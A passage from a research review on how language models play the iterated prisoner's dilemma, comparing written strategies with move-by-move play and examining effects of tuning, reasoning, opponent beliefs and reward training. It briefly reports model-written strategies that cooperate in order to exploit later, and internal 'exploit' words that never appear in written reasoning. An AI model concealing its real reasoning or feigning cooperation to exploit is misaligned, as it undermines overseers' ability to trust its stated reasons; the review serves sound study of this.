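The claim that the provider best predicts the outcome is also doubtful. With the Default wording and an even start, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same 2 percent rate as the Claude and OpenAI models, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro was higher, at 14 percent. In this study, each provider's own model also converted the strategies into programs, so differences in coding could have affected the results. Willis and colleagues avoided this problem by using GPT-4o for every conversion.

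Zúñiga Bolívar likewise used one converter for all four Chinese models and found that their rates ranged from 1 to 9 percent under the same conditions. He checked the converter by replacing 8 of every 75 programs, and no model's rate moved by more than 4 points. This check is reassuring but limited, since about nine tenths of the programs stayed the same. All of these studies rerun the simulation many times with one set of strategies per condition, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the model wrote a new set.

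The advantage of cooperative strategies may not extend to larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote selfish and collective strategies for dilemmas with many players. In a simulation where users imitated others who earned more, selfish strategies came to dominate in the larger groups. In one of the games, a player gives up 1 point to add 2 points to a pot that everyone shares equally. A contributor gets back half a point in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Players see only how many others cooperated, so they can't punish an individual defector the way Tit for Tat does.

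Feedback can also lead models to write quite different strategies. In *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators*, five models repeatedly revised their programs after seeing tournament results. Some of the resulting strategies cooperated and outperformed standard reciprocal ones, while others cooperated at first in order to exploit the opponent later.

### Does the neutral instruction reveal a default?

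The neutral instruction comes closest to testing a model's default strategy, because it doesn't tell the model to be kind or hostile. The results are good evidence that models write nice, retaliatory strategies without being told to cooperate. GPT-5.4 Mini was a partial exception, since the programs it wrote under this instruction cooperated with each other in only 88 percent of rounds.

Willis and colleagues suggest that the models either have a cooperative bias or can't distinguish neutral from cooperative in this game. A simpler possibility is that a neutral strategist, with no bias towards cooperation, would choose Tit for Tat because it is a sensible choice for someone who only wants points in a game of 1,000 rounds.

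A model may also be drawing on text about the game in its training data. Even with the Prose wording, the models seemed to recognise the structure of the prisoner's dilemma and apply strategies from game theory. Tit for Tat is the most famous of these, so a model could give it from memory when asked for a strategy, yet choose other moves when it sees only the last few rounds and has to reply with a single letter.

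### Do models play the strategies they write?

No published study appears to have asked a model for a complete strategy and then had the same model play move by move under the same rules. Comparisons between studies suggest that a model's written strategy can differ from how it plays. When Pal and colleagues asked GPT-4o for single moves, its answers fitted Grudger perfectly, but the neutral programs it wrote for Willis and colleagues were more forgiving than Tit for Tat. However, the two studies used different prompts, and a few extremely forgiving programs among the 25 could have raised the average cooperation rate.

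Gemini 3.1 Pro's play can also be roughly compared with the programs it wrote. In Affonso's ten-round games, it sometimes opened with defection and always defected in the last round. Its cooperative programs cooperated with each other in 99.9 percent of rounds and averaged 2.998 points. Two players would get exactly these figures if both defected in only one of 1,000 rounds, whether it was the first or the last. Averages over 1,000 rounds therefore give almost no information about opening and closing moves, where models have differed a great deal in actual play.

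People usually play similar strategies whether they choose them in advance or decide round by round. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) cites two experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the strategies people chose in advance were distributed much like those estimated from their round-by-round play. In the paper's own experiment, people first practised playing round by round. The models had no such practice before writing their strategies.

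How researchers ask for a strategy can still affect play. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) studied a game in which players take turns choosing whether to end or continue it. Asking people for a full strategy did not significantly change when games ended, but asking for a shortened one made games last significantly longer.

There is some evidence that models act on plans they make just before a move. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote a private plan, announced a move and then chose one, over ten rounds of several games. When a model broke its announcement, it had usually written in its private plan that it would. But a plan for the next move is much easier to follow than a strategy for a whole match.

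In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found a gap between what models believe and what they do in games with hidden information. They estimated the models' beliefs from their internal activity and calculated that acting optimally on those beliefs would have improved payoffs in about 95 percent of games. A similar gap could make a model play worse than a strategy it can write, though the experiment didn't test written strategies.

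## Why do models have these defaults?

A strategy's rank in a tournament can't by itself explain why a model plays it, because developers don't select models by their tournament scores. For example, GPT-4o's answers fitted Grudger perfectly, although Grudger finished 52nd in Axelrod's second tournament. Developers first train a model to predict text, then tune it to be a helpful assistant, and often train it to solve problems by reasoning step by step. Points in the iterated prisoner's dilemma affect this process only if someone trains the model on the game.

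Tournament results could still influence a model indirectly, through texts that discuss them. This is one of four possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Models reproduce the game-theory literature | Famous strategies, above all Tit for Tat, and worse play in situations that few texts discuss |
| Training as an assistant favours cooperation | A tuned model cooperates more than the same model before tuning |
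| Training in reasoning favours defection | Models defect more if they reason before answering |
| Models infer what kind of opponent they face | Moves change when the model's estimate of the opponent changes |

### Do models copy the literature?

Models have clearly learned some of the literature. Payne and Alloui-Cros quote an explanation in which Gemini recommends Tit for Tat and calls it nice, retaliatory and forgiving, three of the four properties Axelrod listed. When researchers ask for a complete strategy, most models write something close to Tit for Tat. But when Pal and colleagues asked for single moves, no model's answers matched Tit for Tat exactly.

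It is tempting to see copying in the fact that each model's answers resembled some named strategy. But suppose a model opens with cooperation, continues mutual cooperation and always defects after being exploited. Only its replies to DC (it defected, the opponent cooperated) and DD (both defected) remain open, which leaves four deterministic strategies:

| After DC | After DD | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
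| Defect | Defect | Grudger |
| Defect | Cooperate | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |
| Cooperate | Defect | Tit for Tat |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Forgiver |

All four strategies have names, so a model that chose both replies by coin toss would still match one from the literature. The absence of Tit for Tat isn't strong evidence against copying either, because if five models chose their replies this way, there would be a 24 percent chance that none matched it.

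Pal and colleagues ran a better test, comparing prompts that described one previous round with prompts that described two. Much less has been written about strategies that depend on the last two rounds than about memory-one strategies, so a model that relies on the literature should do worse with the two-round prompt. With one round, all five models had strategies that were equilibria in an endless game and cooperated fully with their own copies. With two rounds, this was still true of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5, but the strategies of Gemini and Llama were no longer equilibria.

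This fits the prediction, but the longer prompt also requires replies in many more situations, which gives the model more chances to include one that an opponent can exploit. The three successes don't rule out copying, because some familiar rules are easy to extend. Grudger's rule, which GPT-4o largely followed, works for any number of rounds.

Knowing the literature also doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it. Game theory texts routinely explain that defecting is best in a known last round, but in the ten-round games that Pal and colleagues ran, only GPT-5 defected in the last round.

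Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory was of little use in their tournaments, because they varied the stopping probability, included a random player and had language models play each other. These features rule out a memorised list of moves, but not a general rule learned from texts, such as "defect if the game will probably end soon". To test whether models learned such a rule from texts about the game, researchers would have to train the same model with and without those texts, and nobody appears to have done this.

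### Does training as an assistant favour cooperation?

Developers commonly use human feedback to train assistants, rewarding the kinds of answers that people prefer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) suggest that this step makes cooperative responses to social dilemmas more likely, even if the original training texts contain every kind of response.

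Affonso similarly suggests that Anthropic's larger models cooperate at high rates because of constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written set of principles. Anthropic's models referred to fairness and mutual benefit in their reasoning two to three times as often as other developers' models did. Affonso acknowledges that such data can't identify the cause. The wording could also be stylistic and have little effect on the models' moves.

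The most direct test would compare a model before and after tuning, but no such comparison appears to have been published for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Sobotka and colleagues compared some open models this way and found similar weaknesses in both versions, but they were studying how well models infer and use hidden information, not how much they cooperate. Affonso mentions research on moral decisions in which tuning with human feedback strengthened a bias towards inaction, which shows that tuning can change choices, although inaction is not the same as cooperation.

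Tuning a model as an assistant evidently isn't enough to make it cooperate. GPT-5 Nano, for example, cooperated only 1.5 percent of the time in Affonso's games. Cooperative models don't cooperate in every situation either. Claude Sonnet 4 opened every repeated game with cooperation in Pal and colleagues' baseline, but always defected when they told it there would be only one round. If training had given it a general preference for being kind to the other player, it should have cooperated in the single round too.

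A narrower explanation is that models choose "cooperate" because it sounds more pleasant than "defect". Fontana and colleagues suggest this preference and trouble using long prompts as two reasons why Llama 2 returned to cooperation late in long games against an opponent that always defected. Llama 2 kept defecting when the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, so a preference for the word wasn't enough to bring it back to cooperation. The newer models that Pal and colleagues tested usually cooperated in the first round even though the prompt called cooperation "L".

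### Does reasoning favour defection?

Li and Shirado found that models cooperated much less when they reasoned before answering, but mostly in games played once. In their prisoner's dilemma, each of two players starts with 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the other, who receives double. The payoffs are therefore T = 300, R = 200, P = 100 and S = 0, and a player earns 100 more by keeping the points, whatever the other does.

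Li and Shirado compared models from four developers with counterparts designed to reason at length. One of their games was a four-player public goods game, in which contributing 100 points to the shared pot returns only 50 to the contributor. They ran each game 100 times per model.

| Model | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 |
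| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96 | 93 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but in the prisoner's dilemma the difference was large only for the OpenAI and Google pairs. DeepSeek V3 already defected nearly always, so its cooperation rate could not fall much further.

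GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than reasoning. Li and Shirado assume that models from the same developer share much of their training because they were released close together, but they can't check this. The Claude comparison avoids this problem because it uses one model with reasoning switched on and off. Cooperation fell by only 4 points there. However, the switch tests only the effect of reasoning before answering. Any effect of being trained to reason could be present in both settings.

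Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in the public goods game, without changing the model. It cooperated 96 percent of the time when it answered directly and 33 percent when it first wrote 15 steps of reasoning. Most of the drop appeared with only five or six steps. In a separate test, asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 57.7 percent. Being asked again could itself suggest that the first answer was wrong, so the test with written steps is stronger evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation.

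In one of their examples, GPT-4o's fifth reasoning step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although the prompt had not told it to pursue its own interest. Reasoning may therefore have this effect by leading a model to adopt a goal that the prompt left open. Pal and colleagues got a similar change by adding the goal themselves. GPT-4o nearly always defected when they told it to maximise its own points.

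### One round or many?

Defecting is the textbook answer in a single round, so a model that reasons its way there has solved the game correctly. The wording of the prompt affects whether a model needs to reason in order to defect. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 answers for Li and Shirado, but in none of 50 when Pal and colleagues described a single round. Pal and colleagues told it there would be no further interaction, while Li and Shirado said future interaction was uncertain. Cooperating also meant giving someone points in Li and Shirado's game, but not in Pal and colleagues' game. Either difference could explain why GPT-4o defected without reasoning in one study and rarely defected in the other.

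In a repeated game, careful reasoning about later rounds could just as well lead a model to cooperate. Li and Shirado ran a ten-round public goods game in groups with different numbers of GPT-4o and o1 players. All-GPT-4o groups nearly always cooperated and earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20 percent of the time and averaged 740. These figures appear to be how much more a whole group earned than it would have if everyone had kept all their points. That gain would be 4,000 if everyone always contributed.

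In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, but the groups as a whole earned less. Over time, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed more, so neither model simply followed a fixed rule. In groups with two of each model, cooperation started at 57.5 percent and eventually fell below 50 percent.

This experiment provides little evidence about how models reason when they know that a game will continue, because Li and Shirado didn't tell the models that the game would repeat, and each prompt described only the previous round.

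The evidence on how reasoning affects cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas is mixed. Pal and colleagues ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, and it always cooperated in the first round. Extended reasoning made almost no difference in Affonso's ten-round games. *The Memory Curse* reports that Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout cooperated at least 99.9 percent of the time without reasoning, whether they had access to no earlier rounds or to 80, so reasoning could hardly have increased their cooperation.

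In one experiment, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 defected much more after reasoning, even in a repeated game. The experiment also measured what the model inferred about its opponent.

### Does the model's estimate of its opponent determine its move?

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube had this model play 250 games of 30 rounds each against five fixed strategies, at the standard payoffs. In the prompt, they told the model there was a 70 percent chance of another round and showed it up to ten rounds of history. They also asked which action would best serve its long-run interest, so the experiment doesn't measure how the model plays by default.

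The researchers split the reasoning in each round into sentences. After each sentence, they stopped the model and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about which of the five strategies the opponent was playing and one about the model's own move. They read the answers from the probabilities the model assigned to each option. "Belief" here means the answer to the first question.

The next table gives the answers before and after the reasoning. It leaves out Grudger because the best move against Grudger changes once someone has defected.

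| Opponent | Identified correctly, before | Identified correctly, after | Chance of defecting, before | Chance of defecting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always Defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random player | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Tit for Tat | 49% | 51% | 29% | 65% |

Reasoning made the model more likely to defect against all four opponents. This improved its play against the three opponents for which defecting is the best reply, but worsened it against Tit for Tat. With a 70 percent chance of another round, always cooperating with Tit for Tat earns 10 points on average, while always defecting earns about 7.3.

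The table therefore supports the idea that reasoning favours defection at least as strongly as it supports the idea that the model adapts to its opponent. The model rarely identified the random player, but it usually chose the right move against it because it tended to defect when uncertain. However, defection rose less against Tit for Tat (36 points, compared with 55 to 59 against the others), and the model cooperated more in rounds where it had correctly identified Tit for Tat. Its estimate of the opponent therefore seems to have had some effect on its moves.

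The order of events also fits this explanation. The belief typically settled 29 percent of the way through the reasoning against Always Defect and 88 percent against Tit for Tat, while the choice of move settled at about 98 percent. For all five opponents, changes in belief also predicted later changes in the move better than the reverse.

Mistakes about Tit for Tat tended to last. In 94.6 percent of the rounds where the model ended with the wrong answer about this opponent, it had held the right one earlier in the same round. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook Tit for Tat for Always Defect. This mistake is sometimes reasonable, because after ten rounds of mutual defection the two strategies look identical in a ten-round history. The model could tell them apart by cooperating once, though it would lose 1 point if the opponent was Always Defect.

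Unlike Tirapongprasert and colleagues, Sobotka and colleagues tested whether directly changing a model's belief would change its move, using Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. The beliefs they read from a model's internal activity were usually more accurate than those the model stated when asked. But altering this activity to push the model towards a particular belief changed its moves only weakly. Stating the belief in the prompt affected the moves more, though it didn't consistently raise payoffs.

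These results count against a strong version of the explanation, in which a model works out its opponent's type and then plays the best reply. They may still be compatible with the DeepSeek results. In the repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues asked for a single letter with no explanation, while the DeepSeek model wrote out its reasoning first. A belief may have more influence on a model's choice once the model has written it down. The games also differed. Sobotka and colleagues used random payoffs and opponents that didn't respond to the model's moves, so the model had no reciprocity to discover.

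### Are the reasons that models write the causes of their moves?

Payne and Alloui-Cros collected almost 32,000 of the reasons their models wrote before each move. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku then classified a random tenth of those reasons by whether they mentioned how long the game might last and whether they modelled the opponent.

Google's and OpenAI's models both discussed the opponent in about three quarters of the reasons they gave for their moves. Google's models mentioned the length of the game more often, especially when the stopping probability was 75 percent. In that run, they mentioned it in 146 of 148 classified reasons and cooperated in only one of those 146 cases. OpenAI's model mentioned it in three of ten classified reasons and cooperated in all ten cases.

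The exact rates are uncertain. In one table, Google's models mentioned the length of the game in 95 percent of their reasons, but the counts in another table come to 70 percent. For OpenAI's models, the figures are 76 and 58 percent. The two classifiers also applied different criteria for modelling an opponent. Gemini counted only reasons that included a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, while Claude counted any reason that depended on the opponent's earlier moves.

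Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models' written reasons are part of how they decide. The models write their reasons before each move, and the reasons correlate with the moves. For example, in games with a 10 percent stopping probability, OpenAI's models cooperated 86 percent of the time when they modelled the opponent in their reasons and 100 percent when they didn't.

First moves could explain much of that difference. In the first round, models have no history to discuss, and OpenAI's models usually cooperated. About one in ten moves is a first move in games of this length, which is close to the share of reasons that contained no opponent modelling (27 of 243, or one in nine).

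Payne and Alloui-Cros also report that after an opponent defected, OpenAI's models retaliated 76 percent of the time when they modelled the opponent and never when they didn't. First moves can't explain this difference, because every case follows a defection. But a reason for retaliating will normally mention what the opponent did, which is enough to count as modelling under the looser definition. So the same correlation would appear if a model had already chosen to retaliate and then wrote a justification.

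The best example in favour of their view contains a miscalculation. In the run with a 75 percent stopping probability, only one of Gemini's stated reasons for cooperating mentioned the match's length, and it put the average at four rounds. The correct average is 1.33, and four would be correct for a stopping probability of 25 percent. The error may well have caused the cooperation, though a single case can't rule out that Gemini was already inclined to cooperate and that its stated reason followed from that inclination.

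A stronger test is to interrupt or alter the reasoning and see whether the move changes. The DeepSeek experiment interrupted it. Against Always Cooperate, the model's chance of defecting rose from 27 percent with no reasoning to 83 percent with all of it, so the text as a whole had a large effect. This doesn't show that the model defected for the reason it stated.

Written reasons can also be incomplete. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method that translates a model's internal activity into the words it might be about to produce. In one game against Tit for Tat, words such as "exploit" appeared internally 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model wrote anything similar. In about 74 percent of rounds, words about exploitation appeared internally but never in the written reasoning. But the method lists 20 candidate words at every position, and a word can be on the list without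 affecting the move.

### What happens when researchers change the reward?

Researchers can test the effect of training directly by rewarding a model for particular outcomes in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) did this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, replacing human feedback with explicit moral rewards, some based on the model's actions and others on their consequences. The model trained against Tit for Tat or another language model that was learning at the same time.

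With payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the reward used in training can change which strategy is best. If the reward is the two players' combined points, Always Cooperate is best, because cooperating adds 2 points to the total whatever the other player does. If the reward is the model's own points, the best strategy depends on the opponent and on whether training takes later rounds into account. Against Tit for Tat, a model that learns only from the current round's points should defect, while one that learns from the total over a long game should cooperate.

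Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had developed earlier. Some, but not all, of the moral strategies learned in the prisoner's dilemma also carried over to several other games with two players and two moves.

*Pedagogical Games* tested whether such training also carries over to tasks that don't resemble games. The researchers trained a model only on numerical games with no moral language. Harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments fell by up to 35 percent, but only when the training used repeated public goods games. The choice of game may therefore matter as much as using a moral reward.

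These experiments show that rewards can produce a strategy, but not that existing defaults arose this way. A developer could produce the same behaviour through human feedback, or unintentionally.

Training a model towards a goal also doesn't fully determine its moves. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained one model on examples of self-interested choices and another on examples that gave weight to morality. In a trust game, the moral model nearly always invested and usually returned the other player's trust. But in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, both models always proposed an equal split. The self-interested model's offers were consistent with what it predicted about the other player. A selfish player who expects people to reject unequal offers has good reason to make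 an equal one, so the same move can come from different goals.
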